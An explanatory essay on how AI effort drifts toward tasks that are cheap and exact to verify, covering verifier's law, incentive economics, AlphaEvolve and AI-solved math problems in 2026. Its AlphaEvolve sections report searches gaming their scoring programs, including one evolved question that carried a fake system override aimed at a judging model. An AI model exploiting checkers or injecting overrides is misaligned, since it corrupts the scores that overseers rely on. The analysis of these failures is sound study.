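# Optimization toward what is cheap and exact to verify

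## How effort drifts toward what can be checked

Automated systems that search for new results need a signal of whether an attempt succeeded, and so does the training of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). For some tasks, a computer program can supply that signal in seconds and without error. Proofs in a formal language are one example, and short pieces of code with tests come close. For other tasks, the signal depends on an expert's judgment, takes years to arrive, or never comes. AI has improved fastest on tasks that can be checked easily and exactly. Critics argue that researchers have shifted their effort toward these tasks and away from the questions that matter most, and that AI systems have ended up with uneven abilities. Defenders answer that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others, and that people keep finding ways to check more.

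Solving a Sudoku means trying many numbers, while checking a finished grid means reading it through once. The reverse is true of an essay full of factual claims, which a fluent writer can produce in an hour but a careful reader may need a day to confirm. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, uses both examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) and adds a more extreme one. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet does people any good. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, doing the work takes about as long as checking it.

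### Cheap, exact and valid

A checker is a procedure that returns a verdict on whether, or how well, an attempt succeeded. AI papers often call it a "verifier". A checker is cheap if each verdict takes so little time and money that a developer can ask for millions of them. It is exact if it is never wrong about the condition it tests, and valid if that condition is what people want. Treating these three properties as one causes a good deal of confusion.

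A proof checker is a program that verifies a formal proof line by line. It is cheap to run and exact, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Software tests are also cheap, and exact about the inputs they contain, but code can pass all of them and still be very hard to maintain. A large clinical trial is expensive and its results have statistical error, but it measures the outcome people care about, which is whether patients get better.

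When a checker is not fully valid, its score becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they value. The temptation to optimize a proxy is greatest on open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable results and no agreed automatic test of success, such as writing a good essay or choosing a research topic. People working on these tasks must either use a proxy or do without a score.

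Whether a task is easy to check also depends on whether someone has already built a way to check it. Wei points out that a competition mathematics problem is trivial to mark with the answer key in hand, and that coding sites such as LeetCode write large sets of tests in advance so that a machine can judge any submission immediately. A task may therefore be hard to check because of its nature, or because nobody has built a checker yet. Building a checker also tends to make the assessment less valid. An answer key, for example, records the final number but not the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns full marks.

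### Verifier's law

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rewards the model when its answer matches a reference answer or its code passes tests. For tasks without a reference answer, developers can use a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score whole responses.

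Wei's "verifier's law" is a generalization about this kind of training. It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose, since nobody has a scale for verifiability, but Wei lists the properties that count:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
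2. Speed: a verdict takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a machine can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, don't provide a continuous reward because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail results still gives a graded score. "Cheap", as used above, covers both speed and scale. The low-noise requirement does not separate exactness from validity. A checker that gives perfectly consistent verdicts on the wrong condition has no noise in the ordinary sense, and a model can train on it very efficiently.

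The law holds because a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and it learns most when developers can make a great many of them and each carries a lot of information about what worked. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes nearly the same position in *Verifiability*, where he asks whether an AI can practise a task. To practise, it must be able to start again from scratch, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. In the 1980s, he writes, the tasks open to automation were those that a programmer could specify as fixed rules, such as typing and bookkeeping. Now they are those whose results a program can verify. On other tasks, AI has to improve by imitating human examples or through transfer, in which training on some tasks improves performance on tasks outside the training set. Karpathy regards transfer as something to hope for.

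Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Wei also notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. *Benchmarking real work* makes a similar complaint that tests of how long a task AI can complete undersample tasks that are hard to evaluate, although long software projects in real life contain many of them.

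Some forecasters now make separate predictions for work that is easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on reasonably difficult software engineering (SWE) tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy and cheap to verify and needed little novel thinking. The same post put the chance of fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. The gap between the two forecasts is a fair measure of how much ease of checking can matter.

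Verifier's law predicts where AI will improve but doesn't address whether the pattern does harm. Wei expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks, and calls the prospect exciting.

### What the critics claim

Critics think that drift, the movement of effort, computing power or training toward tasks whose results can be checked easily and exactly, is a mistake, or at least has drawbacks that nobody is counting. They usually compare it to the streetlight effect, named after the old joke about a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a lamp-post because the light is better there. People search where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which lists the tasks that make up AI research in the manner of the US government's catalogue of occupations, uses "streetlighting" to mean forecasting by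 extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

The complaint contains three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The first is that researchers and funders choose problems because a checker exists, and neglect more important ones. One could test this by tracking which topics gain and lose researchers as tools and data arrive. The second is that training builds a model's checkable skills at the expense of its other skills. Testing this requires measuring the same model on open-ended work before and after training. The third is that the score can replace the goal even within a single task, so that the score rises while what it was meant to measure stops improving. The natural test is an end-to-end evaluation, which judges the final result in the setting where people will use it.

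Valid checks don't ensure that effort goes to the right problems. A mathematician who works only on problems with machine-checkable answers may produce sound theorems while neglecting better questions. A company may train its model using only valid checkers and find that the model's essays get worse. But focusing on checkable work can make sense if it is likely to be nearly as valuable as the alternatives. The criticism holds only if the neglected work is worth a good deal more.

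### Paying for what shows

Economists encountered this problem in the design of pay long before language models existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered. The standard economic theory of the time modelled only one task and could only support the supporters' view, so Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model with several tasks.

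An employer wants a worker to do two things. The worker chooses effort e₁ and e₂ at a personal cost C(e₁, e₂), and the employer gains B(e₁, e₂). The employer cannot see effort, only a signal for each task, which equals effort plus random noise. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate α for every unit of signal. The worker adds effort to a task until a little more would cost as much as it pays, and a worker who dislikes risk also wants compensation for noisy pay. Now suppose that task 1, basic skills, gives a usable signal, and that task 2, higher-order thinking, gives none. As long as the teacher still does some of both, the best pay rate for basic skills is

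α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from slightly more effort on each task, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ₁² is the noise in the signal. The terms with C describe how the worker's marginal costs change, and C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching that the teacher drops for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of what it crowds out. If it crowds out enough, the best rate is zero or negative, even though basic skills are worth having and even if the test measures them perfectly.

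Holmstrom and Milgrom give the extreme case of a home-building contractor whose punctuality the owner can measure but whose care and courtesy the owner cannot. An hour spent on either is the same to the contractor, so any bonus for finishing on time draws every hour toward speed. If a job without care is worth nothing, a fixed wage beats every bonus scheme, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. They cite a study of electronics firms in which difficulty in measuring individual salespeople's results was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. This gives the theory some support, since it expects employed staff to have weaker commissions. They also give a cruder example, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own rating.

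The contractor result depends on a worker who does a decent amount of work without any bonus. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, because the method changes nothing without a reward. The closest thing is what the model already learned from imitating human text. The advice to soften incentives therefore suits research managers and funders better than a training algorithm. The advice on job design applies more easily to AI, which is to put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and unmeasured tasks in another, so the two kinds don't compete for the same hours. A lab could divide its budgets the same way.

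When the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the formula gives a higher reward for the measured task. Transfer between tasks plays the same role in AI training.

### The 2026 version

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the idea from one employer to a whole economy with artificial general intelligence, AI that can act with broad autonomy across many kinds of work. In the paper's model, the cost to automate a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost to verify the result stays high because human time and experience are limited. The paper calls the distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap", and in the model this gap keeps widening. Economists used to predict which jobs machines would take by sorting them into routine and non-routine. Catalini and colleagues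 instead sort them into measurable and non-measurable, regardless of the job's prestige.

They argue that this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can verify each output in seconds. Problems arise when work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms have a private reason to use the output anyway, since they keep the savings and others bear much of the risk. The agents then meet measurable proxies while missing what people intended. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray's account of the theory for MIT's business school, gives programming as a clear example, where tools write thousands of lines in minutes, reviewers cannot keep up, and the code often ships anyway. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model, the employer suffers from bad measurement and so has a strong reason to weaken the incentive. The conclusion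 here is harsher because a firm that passes the damage on lacks that reason.

The same model also includes forces that counter this drift. As the price of measurable work falls toward the cost of computing, profits move to whatever remains scarce, such as trusted data, verification itself and long-horizon research. Catalini and colleagues advise investors to put their money there. AI also turns unstructured activity into data, so more of it can be measured. If these forces are strong, the drift partly corrects itself. The paper is a theory with worked predictions and does not estimate their strength. It does cite one estimate of how much missing measurements limit AI's gains. The economist Daron Acemoglu put AI's contribution to productivity over ten years at no more than 0.66%, then lowered this to under 0.53% because some tasks lack objective outcomes from which a machine could learn. That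 estimate dates from 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced considerably since.

### A worked example

How much could drift cost? Here is an invented laboratory, with numbers that come from no study. It has 100 units of effort to split between checkable work c and other work u. The true value of what it produces is

10√c + 10√(u + t·c)

The square roots represent diminishing returns, and the two kinds of work count equally. The number t represents transfer, so each unit of checkable work also does the job of t units of other work. The laboratory measures all of the first term but only a fifth of the second, so it chooses the split that maximizes 10√c + 2√(u + t·c).

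With no transfer, the laboratory stops shifting effort when another unit would add the same visible value on either side. That happens when c is 25 times u, or about 96 units to 4. The true value is then about 118, roughly 17% below the maximum of 141 that an even split would give. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of transfer, and for a laboratory whose measurements capture half of the second term.

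| Transfer t | Best number of checkable units | Choice and loss when a fifth is visible | Choice and loss when half is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 43 | 87 units, 18% | 71 units, 5% |
| 0 | 50 | 96 units, 17% | 80 units, 5% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 100 units, 9% | 91 units, 5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 units, none | 100 units, none |

A small amount of transfer nearly halves the loss for the laboratory with poor measurements, even though it now abandons other work altogether. Once transfer (t) passes about 0.38, putting everything into checkable work is the right choice, even for a laboratory with perfect measurements. A negative t, where training on checkable tasks damages other abilities, slightly increases the loss. Better measurement also reduces the loss. With no transfer, measuring half of the hidden value instead of a fifth cuts it from 17% to 5%.

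The sizes of the losses depend on the assumptions, above all on the equal weights. Someone who thinks the uncheckable work matters ten times as much will get far larger losses. But the example shows why two people can disagree about whether anything is wrong at a laboratory that puts 96% of its effort into checkable work. They hold different views of t and of how much unseen value anyone is measuring, and experiments can inform both.

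### Several ways to be hard to check

The example treats other work as one category, and discussions of AI often do the same with "hard-to-verify tasks", although the problems grouped under that label have quite different remedies. Some tasks are hard to verify only because checking them is expensive. Competent people would agree on the findings of a security audit of a large program, for example, but they need weeks to reach them. More money or cheaper labour, including AI labour, solves this problem, so such tasks will probably be automated early.

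Other checks are slow. Nobody can grade a strategy memo or a forecast the day it is written. Six months later, the predictions have come true or failed, and the decisions that followed the memo have had their effects. A developer can save the old attempts and train on the results when they come in, and companies already get some of this delayed feedback from users who return weeks later with a complaint. The difficulty is getting enough results, because they arrive slowly and reinforcement learning needs a great many.

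Time and money help much less with a task whose goal people dispute. *Benchmarking real work* calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, and separates tasks with an unclear goal from tasks where everyone knows the goal but cannot easily tell whether an attempt reached it. Writing a fair history of a civil war has an unclear goal. People can still rate such a history, and a reward model can learn to predict their ratings, but the score will reflect the particular raters who took part.

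Two further obstacles arise mainly in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems may produce arguments that humans cannot evaluate at all. Asking a second AI may help little, since systems that share weights, data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, originally a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, adds that some tasks are unsafe to verify. The most direct way to learn whether a powerful system would behave well when nobody could stop it is to put it in that position, but if it behaved badly, the test itself would cause the disaster.

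Finally, a task can look uncheckable because the attempts are so poor. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a small experiment in which twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to rebuild an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the 2018 experiment, two players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, and one of them argues for a false answer. The checker was a list of 14 requirements. On a pass-or-fail test, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the attempts were so far off that a checker would have found almost no difference between them, and the task would have looked unsuitable for RLVR.

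It is one code-heavy task with three attempts per model, so it cannot show that research judgment or good writing is improving unseen in the same way. The list of 14 requirements was also possible only because there was a finished paper to compare against, which a new research idea does not have.

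## AlphaEvolve and the need for a scoring program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. It works only where somebody can write a program to score the results. The mathematicians who used it kept unusually full records of which problems they tried, how the scoring failed and what they changed. Their records make AlphaEvolve a good test case for the claim that what people study depends on which checkers they have.

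### How the search works

DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch (2023) had a language model rewrite one short function many times and kept the versions that scored best. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, a puzzle about large sets of points with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve extends the method to whole files of code. The loop, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), runs like this:

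1. A person writes the scoring program, which takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numbers, higher being better. The person also supplies a first attempt, however crude, and marks the parts of the code that may change.
2. The system picks a "parent" from its database of earlier programs and puts it into a prompt, along with a few other programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent. In 2025 this was a mix of two Gemini models, one faster and one stronger.
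4. The scoring program runs the edited code. It can start with small tests, so that bad candidates fail before they use much computing time.
5. The new program enters the database with its score. Good scorers tend to become parents, although the database also keeps some variety.

For example, to search for the largest network with a certain property, the scoring program runs the evolved code to produce a network, checks the property and returns the network's size. In most of the mathematical work, the evolved code is itself a search routine that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

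AlphaEvolve's most famous early result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had beaten it in this setting for 56 years.

Novikov and colleagues call automated evaluation a key advantage but also "a limitation", since it rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. They therefore kept to mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a problem is "not yet ready for AlphaEvolve" if nothing can produce a number automatically, and the customer's main task is then to build a surrogate or simulation that can. Since a surrogate is a proxy, this amounts to advising customers to find a proxy before they start searching.

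### Sixty-seven problems

The largest published trial of AlphaEvolve appeared in November 2025, when Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician Terence Tao and a fourth author reported results on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They took solved and unsolved problems from the literature, mainly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. Most could be restated as finding an upper or lower bound on some number. Colleagues suggested a few of the problems, and a literature search using a Gemini model suggested one.

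The method usually suits only one side of such a problem. The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, proving that at least 593 fit. But an arrangement can't prove that 594 don't fit, and the team had no way of using AlphaEvolve to lower the best upper limit, which was 868.

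Georgiev and colleagues report, without an exact tally, that the system matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Novikov and colleagues, working from an earlier list of more than 50 problems, put the shares at about 75% and 20%. Davis (2025), in the outside review *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, counted thirteen mathematical successes for AlphaEvolve and four for FunSearch. People chose the problems on these lists to suit the tool, so the rates are weak evidence about mathematics as a whole. Many of the old records were probably already optimal, though, so matching them was the best possible result.

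| Problem | Best earlier result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Side of the smallest cube known to hold 11 unit cubes (less is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Exponent comparing the sums and differences of sets of whole numbers (more is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s whose evenly spaced sums never exceed 2 in size (more is better) | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |
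| Elementary lower bound related to the prime number theorem (more is better, the true value is 1) | 0.9926 | 0.938, with the problem disguised |

The method works best when the score is smooth, which is close to Wei's condition of continuous reward. One problem asks whether seven infinite cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. The team scored each arrangement by adding up how far each pair was from touching, because counting the touching pairs would have given the search almost no guidance. Within two hours, the search reduced the total error to about 10⁻²³. Earlier calculations had taken months of computer time.

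Georgiev and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve excelled at finding constructions that were already within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new idea. They were judging one system in 2025, and AI systems that write proofs have since solved some famous open problems.

### From cheap scoring to exact scoring

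The team's first problem concerned how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the overlap numerically. AlphaEvolve kept proposing wildly irregular functions that the program measured wrongly and gave impossibly high scores. On related problems, the team instead allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width, which a computer can measure exactly, and improved every earlier bound it tried to beat.

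Another problem asks how few triangles a network can contain, given its number of links. Plotted against the number of links, this minimum forms a curve made of arcs that bulge upward. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on the plot. The scoring program joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But a straight line between two points on an arc passes below the arc, so the search spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible and got an area smaller than the true minimum. The team replaced the straight lines with a bound that can never fall below the true curve, and the search then converged on the right answer.

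The team spotted this mistake because mathematicians had already solved the problem. On an open problem, the same score could have passed for a discovery until somebody examined the networks.

Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) gives two more examples. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at equal distances from it. The first scoring program accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many of the corners at almost the same spot. The published version divides the error by the square of the shortest side, so bunching the corners no longer improves the score. With that change, the search found polygons in which every corner has three others at equal distances from it, which mathematicians already knew of, but none with four. The team expected similar trouble with the "moving sofa"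 problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor, so its scoring program counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at every moment, including between the sampled positions. The search then rediscovered the best possible sofa.

An automated search needs a stricter checker than a person does because it selects for errors in the scores. If all the candidates are equally good and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring of 100 candidates will score about 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of a million about 4.9. AlphaEvolve makes this worse by copying and refining candidates that scored well, so it can develop one accidental exploit into more effective ones. An exact checker avoids both problems because its scores have no errors.

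Exact scoring can take more computing time. For one problem in Fourier analysis, the team compared a fast scoring program that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. Better language models have made slow scoring more practical. FunSearch needed millions of samples, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples and can spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating each. At those limits, a million short evaluations and a few thousand long ones both take roughly 300,000 hours, though on different hardware. AlphaEvolve can therefore use a slower checker than FunSearch could, but the checker still needs to be exact.

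The team met that demand partly by changing the questions. One problem asks how often a given number of points and lines in the plane can meet. Rounding makes it impossible to check whether a line passes through a point or just misses it, so the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, knowing that this excluded some configurations. Another problem concerns the peak of a function on a sphere. The peak is slow to compute, so the team began with a kind of average that is faster to compute. The peak is always at least as high as this average, so the results remain true, but they answer a weaker question.

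There is little evidence that people drop a problem when they can't make its checker exact. The team left its first problem behind, but it had a remedy in mind and didn't go back. When a proof in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing computer-checked proofs, the team checked it by hand. Engineers also sometimes keep a checker they know to be broken. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026), a comparison of search strategies, uses a scheduling task whose scoring program never checks that a schedule covers all the work, so a program can finish sooner by leaving jobs out. The study keeps whatever the scoring program accepts, as earlier work did. Researchers have less reason to fix a flawed benchmark than a false mathematical record, because the benchmark still lets them compare their methods, while a false record embarrasses its author as soon as somebody checks it.

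An exact checker can also measure the wrong thing. One long-standing problem concerns how few distinct sums and products a set of numbers can have as the set grows without limit. AlphaEvolve found sets that seemed to beat the known rate of growth, and the scoring program had measured them correctly. After analysing the construction, the team concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would fade as they grew. Hardening the scoring program would not have caught this, because it could only measure finite sets.

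### Do the scoring programs choose the questions?

AlphaEvolve can work on a question only if its answer is an object that a program can build and measure, which excludes explanations, definitions and most proofs that something is impossible. The team tried it on well-known conjectures, which it could at best have refuted. It found no counterexamples to any major one, and Tao points out that the simplest explanation may be that the conjectures are true.

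A score can also reject good ideas early on. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 interview with Tao says the theory that replaced Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy was less accurate at first. It survived because of judgments that nobody can explain well, let alone turn into a training signal. A scoring program that rewarded accuracy would have rejected it. AlphaEvolve lets users add a language model's grade for qualities such as simplicity, which might have saved the theory, but they have to know beforehand which quality to reward.

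Georgiev and colleagues also suggest using such tools to sort large classes of problems, with labels such as "AlphaEvolve-hard" for those on which the tools make little progress, and then directing future research based on the labels. This could help mathematicians avoid wasted effort but, as the critics fear, it could also lead them to judge which problems deserve attention by what one tool does well.

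One argument against the charge is that the work took little time and money. Setting up a problem took the team up to a few hours on average. At three hours each, 67 problems come to about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. Running a search can cost even less, and beating the published record on one simple problem took a few dollars in calls to a small model. Gómez-Serrano said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of the results. The team got comparable ones in a day or two, often outside its own fields. In the same article, Tao described the work as searching long lists for low-hanging fruit, which is tedious and "not something humans want to do". If he is right, the searches took little away from other research.

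The few hours per problem don't include learning the tool or interpreting the output, and Tao writes that designing scoring programs the search can't exploit takes effort. Outside pure mathematics, this work may take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Gómez-Serrano estimates that he now spends about two-thirds of his working time using AI. His schedule doesn't represent the whole field, but it shows how quickly a mathematician's attention can shift.

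People also did much of the thinking around the searches. The team found that experts in a problem always got better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did. In one case, telling the system that a smaller set was possible was enough for it to find one. In another, a complicated construction from AlphaEvolve led the team to a simpler one that used randomness and beat the best known result, and Tao wrote a separate paper on it. Wagner (2025), another of the four authors, argues in the talk *Finding interesting mathematical objects with ML* that good examples are often the crucial part of a problem, because they disprove conjectures and let people spot patterns that become theorems. This would put t above zero in the previous section's invented laboratory, since work on checkable problems also advanced uncheckable ones.

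AlphaEvolve can only work on problems that have a scoring program, but meeting that requirement took these mathematicians little effort, and they came away with ideas that no program had scored. Nobody has measured what they would have done otherwise. The concern is more serious where building the scoring program takes months, because it leaves less time for other research.

### Successors in 2026

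Several systems that followed AlphaEvolve still start from a scoring program for the task. Among them, *EvoX* (2026) lets the search strategy change during a run, and *DeltaEvolve* (2026) also focuses on the search.

Other work lets the scoring program change. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) evolves the evaluator along with programs that compete in adversarial games, because a strategy that beats a fixed set of opponents may lose to new ones. Each game still has a winner, so researchers don't have to invent the basic signal for scoring.

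*MEMENTO* (2026) goes further by having a language model write several candidate scoring programs for software that controls an agent. Each program is run on the same recordings of the agent's behaviour, and a language model then makes several independent judgments about which program to keep, with the majority deciding. No person has to write the scoring program, but the choice of program now depends on a judge that a search may be able to manipulate. AlphaEvolve has already produced an example of such manipulation. A reader noted under Tao's post that, in a side experiment on logic puzzles, it evolved a question that got a perfect score by including a fake system override, which ordered the weaker model answering it to tell only the truth. A majority vote offers little protection if the voting models share the weakness.

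*Janus* (2026) deals with scientific tasks in which the real test exists but is too slow or expensive to run often. A language model writes easy-to-run stand-in scoring programs with adjustable numbers, and the system refits those numbers as its archive of real results grows. Of these designs, this one best protects against the proxy drifting away from the real test, because real outcomes keep correcting the score. It depends on those outcomes, so it can get more out of a slow or expensive test but can't help with a question that no experiment settles.

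## Which open problems AI solved in 2026

AlphaEvolve could work only on questions whose answer was an object that a program could build and measure. A proof checker does not have this limit and can confirm that something is impossible or that a statement holds for infinitely many numbers, which no number of scored examples could establish. Pure mathematics therefore has the best checker of any research field, and if AI solves only convenient problems even there, the critics have a strong case. Their claim can now be tested, because AI systems solved dozens of well-known open problems in 2026.

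### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we first define an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. The proof then writes the two numbers as a = 2m and b = 2n, and uses a previously proved rule of arithmetic to show that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), so the sum is even with k = m + n. Lean expands this proof into explicit steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. If a step fails, Lean rejects the proof and reports where. An AI agent can read the error and try again thousands of times without human supervision.

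Readers have to trust the kernel but not the author, so it doesn't matter whether a language model found the proof by insight or by guessing. The kernel checks that the theorem as written follows from the axioms and definitions as written, but the theorem statement or the axioms and definitions could be wrong.

*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, long before anybody could prove it there. It openly used an axiom called "omitted", which makes every proposition true, as a placeholder for the proofs. With that axiom, Lean would also accept a proof that 1 = 2. Anyone who receives a Lean proof should therefore list the axioms it uses, which takes one command.

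Checking the statement takes more judgment. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the person typing it leaves out "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system would quickly refute it, and Lean would correctly certify the refutation. Everybody would notice this mistake, but a similar one could go unnoticed for a long time in a statement that rests on dozens of specialist definitions. Lean is an exact checker, but its validity depends on whoever wrote the statement.

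On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements take much less work to check than others. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper has 199 pages, but its formal statement has nine lines and uses the standard library's own definition of the function, so a specialist can check the statement quickly. Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI had by then withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14, a rate they considered normal for research mathematics.

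The other 58% of the results had no complete Lean proof, but the model had found arguments for them and written them up as ordinary papers. Solving a problem evidently did not require an exact checker. Models may still have learned to reason by practising on problems with exact checkers, in which case the solutions are an example of that reasoning transferring to other problems.

### Counting the solved problems

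Until the summer, AI's record in mathematics was much as critics would have predicted. Its greatest successes were answers to questions posed by Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), and mathematicians were asking what made those questions unusual. Erdős liked short puzzles about numbers and networks that need little theory to state. But on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line.

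By early December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) finds no precedent for this in the history of science. The closest parallel djbinder offers is the experience of professional Go players after the program AlphaGo. But Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, while a theorem needs to be proved only once.

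Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, so the model could also produce many results of other kinds. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which are the most convenient kind of result for a machine because each is a single object that a program can search for and check.

The importance of the solved problems is harder to establish. One rough measure is how often papers mention a problem. This captures one real kind of importance, since many papers prove theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of the hypothesis removes that assumption from all of them. Problems that papers have mentioned for decades have also resisted many people, so a list of the most-mentioned problems is a poor place to look for neglected easy ones. But papers also mention problems because they are famous or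 make useful opening examples, and a question raised last year has had no time to gather mentions. Large programmes of linked conjectures are hard to count as one problem. A problem also needs a name and a precise statement before anyone can count its mentions or check a solution, so the measure doesn't cover work that never takes the form of a named problem. The Riemann hypothesis would surely rank high on any such count, so AI isn't confined to obscure problems.

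Ranking problems by judged importance avoids some of these faults but has others. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more, based on factors such as a solution's significance, its reach into other fields and the problem's fame. According to the site, the ranking is not a consensus of experts. Leech and colleagues count 90 of these 500 problems in OpenAI's release, and the company had given its model about 4,000 problems in total. If those included all 500, the model made progress on 18% of the top problems and 8% of the rest. If they included fewer, the gap is wider. Extra effort on famous problems may explain part of the gap, since the zeta result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. Even so, one would expect the opposite pattern from a system that could solve only problems nobody cared about.

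The streetlight does show up in the choice of problems that people have prepared for machines. Left to Solve, a site that invites anyone to point an AI agent at an open problem, has collected 57,410 of them and stated 1,939 in Lean, or about 3%. Conjectures.io, which pays bounties through a cryptocurrency network, lists only problems with a Lean statement in its catalogue, *Open problems*. Here is how that catalogue compares with the ranking by importance:

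| Field | ProofAtlas, 500 problems | *Open problems*, 326 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 117 (23%) | 230 (71%) |
| Combinatorics and discrete geometry | 34 (7%) | 77 (24%) |
| Other geometry and topology | 73 (15%) | 3 (1%) |
| Everything else | 276 (55%) | 16 (5%) |

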